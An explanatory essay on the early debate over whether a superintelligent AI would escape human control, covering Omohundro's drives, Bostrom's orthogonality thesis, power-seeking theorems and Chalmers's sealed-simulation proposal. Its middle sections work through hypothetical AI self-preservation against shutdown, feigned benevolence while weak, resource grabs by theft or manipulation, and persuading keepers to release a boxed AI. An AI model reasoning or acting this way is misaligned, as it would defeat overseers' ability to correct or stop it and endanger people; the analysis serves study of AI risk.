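# Whether a superintelligent AI could act beyond human control: the debate of 2008 to 2014 and how it stands now

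## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Between about 2008 and 2014, a small group of philosophers, AI researchers and economists argued over whether people could keep control of machines far better than them at nearly everything, including designing machines. The best known were Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford; Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute in California (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI); the economist Robin Hanson; and the philosopher David Chalmers. No such machine existed. One program of the time could beat the world chess champion and another could win a television quiz, but neither could do much else.

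### Superintelligence, narrow and general

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all fields that matter. The "nearly all" is essential because superiority in a single field, such as a calculator's at long division, is not a cause for concern. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, harshly criticizes most of Bostrom's argument but grants that Bostrom's definition needs its "many domains", since computers have long outperformed people in narrow areas such as arithmetic and chess.

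In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) distinguishes AI of at least human level, AI+ (more intelligent than the most intelligent human) and AI++, his term for superintelligence, which is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He admits that this assumes we can compare amounts of intelligence across very different systems, which some people deny. He measures intelligence purely by a system's outputs, so his definitions don't depend on consciousness. Someone certain that no machine will ever feel anything can still follow the whole debate.

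A narrow system is good at one kind of task, while a general one can take on many kinds, including new ones. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was narrow. The neuroscientist Christof Koch reviewed Bostrom's 2014 book in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* His standard for generality is an ordinary person who can drive a car, ski down a mountain, chat about almost anything, serve on a jury and plan for a retirement decades away.

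### Agents, and how to describe what they pursue

An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some result. A driverless taxi is an agent because it chooses turnings to reach an address and changes its route when roadworks block the street. A route planner that prints directions hardly counts as one. Saying that the taxi "wants" to reach the address is shorthand for this behaviour and doesn't imply that it has feelings. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) similarly holds that an AI can count as something that sets goals if its behaviour is goal-directed enough, whether or not it is conscious.

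A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that one can describe an agent as seeking higher numbers. Suppose someone choosing between a picnic and the cinema gives a dry picnic 10, the cinema 6 and a wet picnic 0. The weather is uncertain, so the numbers alone don't settle the choice. Expected utility does: multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up. With a 30% chance of rain the picnic comes to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which beats 6. With a 50% chance it comes to 5, and the cinema wins. (The switch comes at 40%.)

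The description can fit people who never do these sums in their heads. Anything the function leaves out has no effect on the score, which mattered a good deal in the early debate. If the function above has no entry for litter, a picnic that leaves the park full of rubbish scores the same 10 as a tidy one. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the danger to this kind of omission rather than to malice: people need scarce resources to survive, and a powerful system might have other uses for those resources.

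### Control and its levels

In this debate, control means that people can find out what a system is doing, correct it and stop it, and that their decisions take effect. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal has this kind of control. The instructor watches the road, tells the learner to slow down and, if that fails, brakes. Blindfolding the instructor would end this control, and so would cutting the brake cable, even though the pedal would still be there.

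Chin and colleagues complain that writers on "loss of control" seldom explain what control is. They propose a wider definition, in which control is the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not certain to happen anyway, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, which happens anyway, or whether they win a fair lottery. They say control requires four things: the ability to set goals and replace those that fail; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to handle whatever happens in the surroundings; and parts whose own goals don't conflict with those of the whole. A heating system can lack capacity because its boiler is too weak for a blizzard or because its thermostat reads the temperature only once a year.

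Goals form a hierarchy, and people can have control at one level but not at another. The running example is a delivery company. The company decides which parcels should arrive where and by when, and at a higher level how to stay profitable, but it does not decide how a driver steers the truck or unloads the parcels. A closed road can make the day's route unusable, but the company keeps control of its deliveries if it can send the goods another way. Control also always belongs to a particular person or group, so the same event can leave one group in control and another without it.

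This lets Chin and colleagues distinguish losing control of an AI system from losing control of the things people care about, such as a reliable supply of food. Other writers tend to merge the two, and often assume, without showing how, that the first leads to the second. People can also lose control of outcomes without any machine gaining it. For example, fake evidence made with AI can overwhelm the courts even if every system involved does what its user asked.

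Under a definition this wide, somebody is losing some control nearly all the time. Chin and colleagues accept this; they hold that AI far below superintelligence can cause such losses, and that the potential for them has existed for a long time. The statement that people "lost control" of an AI therefore means little unless the reader knows who lost control and at what level. The early debate concerned the most extreme case, in which humanity as a whole can no longer correct or stop a system and so can no longer steer its own future.

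### Three questions that often pass for one

Whether a superintelligent machine would escape human control depends on three things, and people on both sides slid between them:

- Goals: would the machine act against people's wishes?
- Ability: could it get its way if it did?
- Oversight: could people notice and stop it in time?

It may be possible to establish what a machine is trying to do without being able to predict what it will achieve. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues point out that nobody could tell by inspecting Deep Blue that it would beat Kasparov, but that an inspection might show that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones. They hoped to establish something similar about the goals of a far more capable machine. Wilks's main objection to Bostrom also concerns goals. He finds no explanation in Bostrom of where values hostile to people would come from, and thinks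 it at least as plausible that a machine would revere its makers, as most religions revere a creator. If he is right, the machine's goals would make it harmless, however capable it was.

Ability covers everything between having a plan and carrying it out. Wilks gives the example of a superfast mind leafing through a phone directory. It could compute statistics about the names, but its hands would turn the pages no faster than before.

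The loop of sensing, deciding and intervening applies most directly to oversight. People have to see what the system is doing, recognise it as wrong, and intervene while it still helps. Oversight fails if any one of these steps fails. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, finds "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

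Control would fail in the way the early writers feared only if all three answers were bad. If the first answer has a one-half chance of being bad, and each later answer has a one-half chance of being bad given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all three are bad is one in eight. Estimating the three chances separately and multiplying them would be a mistake, because the answers affect one another. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues suggest that an unsafe system might imitate benevolence while it is weak, since being destroyed would keep it from working toward its goals. Its bad goals and high ability would then make oversight harder.

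Losing a contest to a machine, losing control of it and being harmed through it are also different things. Kasparov lost to Deep Blue, but IBM's staff could have switched the computer off at any point in the match. Chin and colleagues mention an Air Canada chatbot that issued discounts against company policy. The airline lost some control at a low level, but the customers were if anything better off. Harm can also come from a machine that does exactly what its users want. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said in November 2026 that there was evidence AI had assisted a cyberattack on the country's work and pensions ministry, The Straits Times reported. If so, the tools presumably did what the attackers wanted.

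### From Good's condition to Bostrom's book

The worry is about as old as the computer. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted by Wilks). The same year, he wrote that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes this line in *AI Risk & Opportunity* as an early statement of the idea that machine intelligence could lead rapidly to a machine takeover.

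A 1965 passage by the statistician I. J. Good was well known in the early debate. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

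Later writers often drop the condition. Chalmers and MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* both end their quotations just before it. An article in Gizmodo points out this omission and notes that writers also leave out Good's opening claim, that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The missing condition contains most of what people later argued about. It is also strange, because Good required the machine itself to tell people how to control it, which means they would have to trust its advice before they had any independent way to make it trustworthy.

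Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, challenged the condition in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He credits Good with capturing the essence of the runaway but thinks Good stopped before its most disturbing consequences. A machine of the kind Good describes would not be humanity's tool, Vinge writes, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. This comparison bears mainly on ability. It leaves open whether builders could choose a machine's goals, since rabbits did not design people and had no say in what people would want. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

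Fifteen years later the scattered remarks turned into a debate. Its main texts and events, in order:

- 2008: Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives", a conference paper on the tendencies that self-modifying systems with very different goals would share.
- 2008: Yudkowsky's *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), a chapter in an Oxford volume on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited.
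- Late 2008: a long exchange of blog posts on whether a general AI could improve itself very quickly, later collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).
- 2010: Chalmers's paper, which sets out the argument for an intelligence explosion as premises and conclusion.
- 2010: the short statement by Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues of the Singularity Institute's position.
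- 2011: a second debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, this time in person.
- 2012: Muehlhauser's timeline of the early ideas.
- 2013: Yudkowsky's "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", a technical report on how fast such growth might go.
- 2014: Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the book that carried the subject to a general readership.

Little of this debate took place in universities. Chalmers, writing during it, notes that it had mostly taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops of the Singularity Institute, and guesses that its speculative flavour put academics off. Bostrom's book changed that. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* credits him less with new ideas than with bringing the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy body of existing ones, when striking advances in AI had made readers receptive. The name "control problem" spread with the book. Koch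 defines it as the challenge of engineering superintelligent machines so that the outcomes are safe and beneficial for humanity. This is broader than control as defined above, because it also requires good outcomes.

The AI systems these writers knew were modest. Deep Blue played chess. Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, searched a fixed set of documents with what Wilks calls very shallow techniques, and had no representation of what the texts meant. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, and Koch, reviewing Bostrom in 2015, still stressed how far away general AI was. As of December 2026, general models hold conversations on almost any subject, write software and carry out long tasks as agents. Chin and colleagues cite AI agents that accidentally shut down code they were working on at Amazon's cloud service, disrupting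 communications around the world. The AI Security Institute wrote in a letter that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. Burnham read the letter out to a parliamentary committee, and Byrne (2026) reproduces part of it in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute called it highly uncertain how far this will go, and whether AI could come to build more capable AI without human involvement, as Good's argument requires.

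On 30 November 2026, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office called for urgent international agreement on four guardrails. The first is that AI does what people want and that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in".

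## The case that control would be lost

Burnham's first guardrail relies on people still being able to step in when they see a machine going wrong. The pessimists of the early debate expected a superintelligent agent to take that ability away because human intervention would be an obstacle to almost any goal it might have, not because it would hate its makers. They also thought it would be very good at getting round obstacles.

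The first versions of the argument came from Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which he posted online before its publication in 2008, and from Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, then generalised and qualified Omohundro's claims, and his 2014 book built a larger case on them. Put together, their argument runs roughly as follows:

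1. (Power) People will at some point build an agent far more capable than they are at nearly everything.
2. (Motive) Such an agent could have almost any final goal, because intelligence does not bring good goals with it.
3. (Motive) The goal it ends up with will probably leave out something people need.
4. (Motive) Whatever the goal, the agent will usually achieve more of it by staying switched on, keeping the goal unchanged and getting more resources.
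5. (Power) If people object, the agent can get its way.
6. (Power) It reaches that position before anyone, or any other machine, can stop it.

Conclusion: people can no longer correct or stop the agent, and it uses up things they need in order to live.

Omohundro wrote almost entirely about an AI's motives, as did Bostrom in 2012. Bostrom's book also addressed its power to act on them, suggesting that the first superintelligence might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to overcome all opposition. Yudkowsky's chapter covers both motive and power. Motive does not imply power, so someone could accept Omohundro's whole argument and still expect nothing worse than a machine that has reason to avoid being switched off but no way to prevent it.

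### Almost any goal

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The name comes from picturing intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at nearly every point. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and this skill does not determine which ends a system pursues. A superintelligent system's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

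He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Many people's first reaction is that a truly intelligent being would see that counting sand is pointless. Bostrom replies that this uses a richer notion of reason than he needs. He borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way except that he is indifferent to whatever will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a pinprick on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be an excellent planner, and his planning is what other people would have to reckon with. Bostrom says the same about morality. Even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully grasps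 them, an agent might plan superbly and lack whatever it takes to grasp them. (Others held that intelligence does bring good values; part of that quarrel is over what the word covers.)

The thesis is about which agents are possible, and doesn't establish how likely an AI is to have a bad goal. Bostrom adds in a note that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence any particular goal would be easy in practice. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* defends a narrower version made up of three claims: agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe; if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals; and the same holds for any superintelligence that people build directly or indirectly. Yudkowsky had challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which step of the argument he denied. On this step, Caplan (2016) agreed that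 AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of the wording too full of jargon to judge.

Yudkowsky's chapter tried to fill that gap by describing two ways well-meaning builders could go wrong. In a philosophical failure, they build what they intended to, but it is the wrong thing. His example is a programmer who instructs an AI to bring about communism, libertarianism or some other favourite system, believing it will make people happy. The programmer has fixed the means and given the AI no way to reconsider them in light of the results. In a technical failure, the code doesn't do what the programmers think it does. Yudkowsky's example is a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who wanted machines to learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and what they learned to be built in as their basic values. Yudkowsky objects that a network trained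 to tell smiling faces from frowning ones might also respond to a tiny picture of a smiley. Nobody would notice during development, because the machine could produce smiles only by pleasing people, but a superintelligence could cover the galaxy with microscopic smileys. Hibbard replied that the analogy with a picture classifier does not carry over to reinforcement learning in general, in which a system learns from rewards.

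In this example, the programmers can rewrite the machine without its consent while they are cleverer than it is. Once it is cleverer, they depend on whatever goals they gave it earlier. If those goals turn out badly, the AI may resist correction, and Yudkowsky thinks it would probably win. He doesn't show that such errors are more likely than not. He thinks that only a small share of possible outcomes are good and that reaching one takes deliberate design, as building a bridge that stands up does. He therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects a good outcome by luck.

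### Reading human motives into machines

Yudkowsky thought people were badly placed to judge any of this because they picture a machine's mind as a version of their own. He traced this habit to evolution. If a bodily mechanism needed ten genes and half the population carried each one, only one individual in 1,024 would have the whole mechanism, so natural selection could hardly favour it. Complicated machinery therefore has to be nearly universal within a species. Because people share almost all of their mental equipment, they take it for granted and can predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place. Two AI designs, he suggested, might have less in common with each other than a person has with a petunia.

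People seem to imagine a computer as having human limits even when they know it doesn't. Yudkowsky cites an experiment by Barrett and Keil (1996), who told people stories about a computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. When the subjects retold the stories or answered questions about them, they tended to treat Uncomp as if it were in one place and did one thing at a time.

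He aims this warning at both optimists and pessimists. He mocks the argument that because a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The argument gives no reason why a superintelligence would want to bake them. "It could wipe us out, so it will" and "it could cure disease, so it will" also leave out the motive. By this standard, Wilks, who suggested that a machine might revere its makers, needs to explain where the reverence would come from. The pessimists also need to explain where a dangerous motive would come from, and Omohundro offered an explanation that doesn't rely on any human emotion.

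### Omohundro's drives

In a ten-minute talk in Memphis in March 2008, Omohundro says that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous (transcript in *AGI-08 Talk*, 2009). He defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whether it is built from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. He uses "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom prefers "convergent instrumental goals" because "drive" suggests an urge. He points out that most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would call that a drive.

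**Self-improvement.** A better algorithm takes effort to develop once but helps for as long as the system runs, so improvements help most when made early. But a careless change that introduced a small error into the system's goals would spoil everything it did afterwards. Omohundro therefore expects systems to study themselves closely before making changes and to write their goals down explicitly, as a utility function. He also expects them to remove inconsistencies from their preferences, because someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever, burning petrol without ending up better off. He doubts it would help to lock a system out of its own code or give it a kind of revulsion against changing itself, because the system would treat the obstacle as another problem to solve, perhaps by building a second agent to do the forbidden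 computing.

Bostrom is more guarded about whether an agent would seek more intelligence. More intelligence isn't always worth the resources it requires, and an agent with reliable expert advice may need little of its own. He gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. The case for seeking more intelligence is strongest for an agent that has very ambitious goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence.

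**Protecting the utility function.** An agent judges a proposed change of goals by the goals it has now. An agent that loves books has reason to stop anyone from turning it into one that burns them, because it would then destroy what it now values. A chess robot would resist even being given the extra goal of playing checkers, which would take time from chess. Bostrom thinks this tendency is in a sense more basic than survival, because a program that can copy itself need not care whether one particular copy continues, as long as something with the same goal does.

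There are more exceptions to the rule that an agent will protect its goals from change than summaries usually suggest. Omohundro lists three. An agent may change its goals when it has an odd goal that refers to its own contents, when part of its utility function takes up a lot of storage and is unlikely ever to matter, or when visibly adopting a taste for revenge would deter others. He credits the third to Carl Shulman. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds bargains made under pressure. A defeated military system might accept new goals that keep some of its old ones to avoid destruction, and a criminal system might agree to "rehabilitation" to avoid being locked up. So even on Omohundro's account, people with enough power over a system could get it to accept correction.

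A robot that seeks only to win chess games has reason to stop people from unplugging it, because it can't win while unplugged. This is a problem for roboticists' usual answer to nervous visitors, "We can always unplug it." Omohundro argues that if a roboticist is sure to keep trying, the robot has reason to stop the roboticist permanently, and a utility function that counts only chess wins gives it no reason to avoid murder. By the same reasoning, the robot also has reason to make backups, defend itself against intruders, and place copies of itself in distant locations.

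**Acquiring resources.** More computing power would let a chess-playing robot search more moves, and money would buy it chess books and tutors. Omohundro expects a system to get such things by whatever means work best, including trade, manipulation and theft. He notes that the same pressure also has benefits, because it favours new energy sources and less waste. Bostrom adds that even a system with a modest goal could seek a lot of resources. If it cared only about its home planet, it could still use distant matter for computers and defences. But he says expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that face rivals of similar strength or lack the technology to use more material.

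Omohundro did not think this made AI hopeless. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he writes that he has seen no evidence that giving machines good goals is extremely hard, although simple fixes tend to bring the same behaviour back in a more complicated form. He wanted systems with cooperative goals, backed by laws and enforcement like those that restrain human sociopaths.

### The chess robot in numbers

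Omohundro tells the story of the chess robot without figures, but some invented ones make its logic easier to check. Suppose the robot expects one win a day for 1,000 days, and there is a 10% chance that somebody will unplug it for good at the very start. If it accepts the risk, it can expect

0.9 × 1,000 = 900 wins.

Suppose instead that it can remove the risk by giving up the time for five games, perhaps to hide a spare battery. Then it can expect 1,000 − 5 = 995 wins, so it hides the battery. It would do the same if it had to give up any number of games below 100, the number of wins it would expect to lose to the risk. In general, even without any fear of death, it gains by resisting whenever that loses it fewer wins than the chance of being unplugged multiplied by the wins at stake.

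The argument assumes several things, however. The first is a goal that extends far into the future. With ten days of chess ahead, the robot would give up at most one game to remove the same risk. A robot whose only goal is to win the current game has reason to care about the switch only until that game ends, because nothing later can change the result.

Bostrom argued that even an agent with a limited goal might not stop once it had achieved it. An agent told to make exactly 32 paperclips might finish them and then keep checking that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, since no check makes it perfectly certain. If it aims only to maximize expected utility, and checking uses up nothing it cares about, a gain of one in a billion is enough to keep it checking and gathering resources for more checks. The chess robot could likewise keep confirming that it had won. A time limit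 on the goal removes the agent's interest in the switch only if the agent also treats the result as settled.

The robot must also know that someone might pull its plug. Otherwise it expects to win 1,000 games without doing anything to protect its power, and giving up five games to get a battery would look like a waste. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) goes further, arguing that a chess program searches only chess positions and its goal has no meaning outside them, so no amount of computing power could lead it to defend its power supply. That is right about Deep Blue, which had no representation of a plug or of the people near it. It doesn't apply to the robot Omohundro described, whose actions and predictions cover the room as well as the board. The piece anticipates the reply that a system might have a wider search space. The disagreement is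 therefore about which kind of system people will build, and an agent that runs errands on ordinary computers is much closer to Omohundro's robot than to Deep Blue.

Finally, the robot needs the means to act. Suppose that its attempt to hide a battery works 80% of the time, and that otherwise the staff catch it and unplug it at once. It can expect 0.8 × 995 = 796 wins from resisting, fewer than the 900 it gets by doing nothing, so it leaves the plug alone. If it becomes skilful enough to succeed 95% of the time, it can expect about 945 wins from resisting, so it hides the battery. Resisting becomes the better choice at a success rate of a little over 90%. The robot's goal never changes, and watching it behave well at 80% would have told people very little about what it would do at 95%. Bostrom ends his 2012 paper by warning of this danger. An agent that calculates digits of pi might cooperate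 with people for as long as that yields the most digits, and turn on them when it expects to do better without them.

### Why indifference would be enough

None of these calculations involves ill will. The robot's utility function has no entry for people, just as the picnicker's in the earlier example had none for litter. The AI in Yudkowsky's chapter neither loves nor hates people, but it can use their atoms for something else. Bostrom argues that a machine with a goal as harmless as calculating pi might act against people because they are made of useful matter and because they might try to switch it off or change its goal. A praiseworthy goal can also lead a system to harm people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, repeat Soares's example of a highly capable system that is told to cure cancer and kidnaps people to experiment on.

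Indifference leads to disaster only if the agent is strong enough to ignore everyone else's objections. People are often indifferent to the interests of strangers, but neighbours, police and the need to trade keep most of the damage small. The argument therefore depends heavily on the premises about the AI's power. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to the computer scientist Ernest Davis, lists the abilities Bostrom's case depends on: strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Yudkowsky thought the decisive step would be what he called rapid infrastructure, some means of acting on the physical world on a large scale and at machine speed. His candidate was molecular nanotechnology, which means building machines atom by atom.

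He acknowledged that much of his argument depends on one system pulling ahead. The first AI past some threshold settles the outcome only if it could destroy humanity when its goals are bad, and could hold off later hostile AIs when its goals are good. He thought sudden jumps in ability were most likely but admitted that he could not calculate this. Without such jumps, he wrote, it should be enough for most AIs to be Friendly, his word for having goals that are good for people and stay good. That problem is considerably less frightening, and some mistakes would be tolerable.

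### Attempts at proof

The argument so far rests on examples. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, both connected with MIRI, tried to state the part about resources mathematically. Their model divides the universe into regions, each of which can be in various states. At each step, an agent assigns its resources to regions and acts in them. Its actions can use up resources or produce more. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region, and it always picks the available plan with the highest utility.

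The theorems concern a region the agent doesn't care about, such as the one where people live. A plan for that region is a "cheap lunch" if it returns at least as many resources as it uses and eventually yields new ones, even if it needs some to start. Solar panels are an example, because they give back the energy used to make them.

- The first theorem says that if a cheap lunch is available there, and fits with some best overall plan, then at least one best plan takes resources from the region. The agent may do so.
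- The second says that if those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it possibly could without them, then every best plan takes something from the region. The agent must do so.
- The third extends this to an agent that cares about the region a little. Let *u* be the best it can achieve elsewhere without the region's resources, *U* what it can achieve with them, and Δ the largest difference that the state of the region could make to its utility. If *U* > *u* + Δ, every best plan still takes resources from the region.

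When *u* is 100 and *U* is 120, the theorem guarantees that an agent will interfere with the people's region if the region can change the agent's utility by at most 15. If the region can change it by 25, the theorem doesn't guarantee interference.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the result with a toy universe made of bits. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. It can burn a bit, which permanently scrambles it and yields one unit of energy, and it can spend a unit to flip another bit. If people have a region of four bits that the agent doesn't value, and there are four 0s in a region it does value, the agent burns all four of the people's bits and uses the energy to turn the 0s into 1s. If the agent does value the people's region, it sets bits there to 1 or burns them. In both cases, people who wanted their region to be 0110 don't get it.

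The proofs are short, and the paper admits that they will seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro convincing. Their contribution is to make the argument's assumptions explicit. The agent optimises perfectly, which the paper says amounts to more or less assuming omniscience. It stands outside the world it acts on, so the model can represent its survival only crudely. Regions affect one another only through the agent's resources. Most importantly, the theorems assume that the region where people live offers a "cheap lunch", a way for the agent to gain more resources than it uses. Whether it does depends on how well people can defend themselves. The paper argues that it would, because each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day and the agent would trade with people only while trade brought in more than force. But it concedes that trade might well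 be the easiest course for a machine not much more powerful than humanity as a whole, so the argument still depends on a premise about the machine's power that the proofs do not establish.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, examines what holds for most goals in a given environment. It defines power as how well an agent could do from its current state, averaged over many possible goals. For example, an agent might have to choose between shutdown, which leads to one final state, and staying on, which lets it choose later among three others. If the four final states are ranked at random, shutdown ranks first in one case out of four, so the best policy avoids it in the other three. The paper generalises this result without relying on a particular way of drawing goals. When one choice leaves open everything the other does and more, up to a relabelling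 of the states, then for any assignment of rewards, at least half of the ways of shuffling those rewards among the states make the choice with more options optimal.

This theorem bears more directly on the off switch than the theorems about regions do, but its assumptions are also strong. The environment has finitely many states, the agent follows a perfect policy in it, and the result about shutdown requires the agent to care enough about the distant future. "Most goals" means most reshufflings of rewards among the states, and these may not resemble the goals that training produces. Turner himself later warned against using the theorem to predict how trained networks will behave. The theorem is also about keeping options open, and an agent can keep many options open without taking anything from anyone.

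The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow put Bostrom's whole list to a similar test in "Instrumental Divergence". He imagines a superintelligent agent whose basic desires are picked at random and asks which choices become more likely simply because it is rational. He finds three tendencies: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general tendency towards improving itself or acquiring resources, and concludes that the argument at best weakly supports the claim that superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe. Even a real tendency can tell us very little about what the agent will do. In the example with four final states, the agent avoids shutdown three times out of four, but we can't infer which of the other three states it will choose, or whether any of them is bad for people.

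Christian Tarsney's "Will artificial agents pursue power by default?" (2025) partly answers this. Tarsney agrees that one often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals, so the general claim may predict little. But he thinks it predicts more for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would serve almost any goal. If he is right, the argument about motive is strongest where the agent is already close to overpowering everyone, and Omohundro's hope of treating motive separately looks doubtful. These results also use random goals as a stand-in for goals we don't know. Builders don't choose goals at random, so the value of the results depends on how closely the goals machines actually acquire resemble random ones.

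### The argument in 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, by then the president of MIRI, restated the case for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like present methods and understanding, everyone will die. Their premises about indifference, resources and superior power are much the same as in 2008, but their account of where bad goals come from has changed a good deal.

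In the early texts, a programmer typically writes down a goal and gets it wrong. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) starts instead from the way companies now make AI, which is to adjust billions of numbers automatically until the system's outputs score well. Nobody writes the system's goals, and nobody can yet work them out from the numbers, so the book calls the system "grown" rather than crafted. It predicts that the system will end up with preferences that lead to high scores in training but to other results later. It compares this to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but gave them a taste for sweet food, and they went on to invent sweeteners without calories. Yudkowsky's story of the smileys raised the same worry in 2008 as one way a project might fail, while the 2025 book treats it as the expected result of the standard method.

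That makes the premise about bad goals easier to connect with real systems and to test. It also ties the premise to an analogy with evolution, which is disputed because developers can examine and retrain a model at every stage, whereas evolution had no goal and no one to check the results. The book relies less than the early texts did on a machine rewriting itself within days, since its argument would work equally well for a system that companies had trained to be superhuman.

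The proposed remedy has changed the most. In 2008 Yudkowsky called strategies unworkable if they needed everyone's cooperation, and said he would not argue for restricting the use of supercomputers in AI research. He hoped a small group would work out how to build a Friendly AI before anyone built another kind. He and Soares now ask governments to agree to stop developing superintelligence worldwide and to place the most powerful collections of chips under international monitoring.

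## The case that control could be kept by design

A worldwide halt would be unnecessary if builders could make a superintelligence that stayed open to correction. Several people in the early debate proposed ways to do this, which Chalmers sorted into two kinds. Internal constraints concern what the machine values and what it can do. External constraints concern its relations with people, above all how much contact it has with their world. Training a guard dog not to bite is an internal constraint, and putting it behind a fence is an external one.

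Chalmers doubted that anyone would be able to impose either kind of constraint. They tend to slow the work or make its results less useful, and companies or armies in a race have reason to skip them. He set that problem aside to ask which constraints would help if people did adopt them.

### A sealed world

Chalmers presented his external constraint in a talk in New York in October 2009. Wood (2009), in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, summarised it the next day as four rules: create AI in simulated worlds, allow "no red pills", give it no input from outside, and go slowly. (In the film *The Matrix*, a red pill lets people out of a simulated world.)

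Under this plan, an AI would live in a simulated environment, where it could do as it liked but could not act directly on anything outside. Unlike a robot, it could not directly injure people or compete with them for space. People would watch how it behaved in many settings and then decide whether to give it access to the real world. In principle, generations of AIs could design their successors inside the simulation, all the way to superintelligence, before people let any of them out.

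Chalmers called this ideal a "leakproof singularity" and then argued that nobody could achieve it. To be useful, a machine must at least be observed by people. But what they observe affects them, and they decide whether to let it out, so containment is only as reliable as their judgment. For this reason Chalmers also wanted to keep information about people out of the simulation. Even that would work imperfectly, because the design of the simulated world reveals something about the people who made it. He concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to leave almost certainly would. He cites role-plays that Yudkowsky organised, in which one person played a confined AI and tried to persuade another to release it. These are weak evidence because the transcripts are unpublished, so outsiders can't check what changed anyone's mind.

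Chalmers's argument shows only that no seal on a useful machine can be perfect, and he concludes more than that. Someone who reads only a "yes" or a "no" from a machine is much less exposed to its influence than someone who talks to it all day. To get from "some influence" to "enough influence", Chalmers relies on the machine being overwhelmingly better than people at using whatever influence it has. People could reduce that influence by reading less of the machine's output, though they would also get less use out of it.

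He thought the prospects much better with earlier systems, at or somewhat above human level. A simulation would let people study these for a while without giving them control over anything, and he considered this almost certainly safer than building them as robots. Limited computing power would help too, because a simulated world could run only so much intelligence. Builders could also give the world a simple physics and run the AIs' minds separately from it. Creatures in such a world would find no brains in their own heads, which would make it harder for them to tinker with their own minds. (Chalmers expects that they would become dualists, believing that mind and matter are different substances.)

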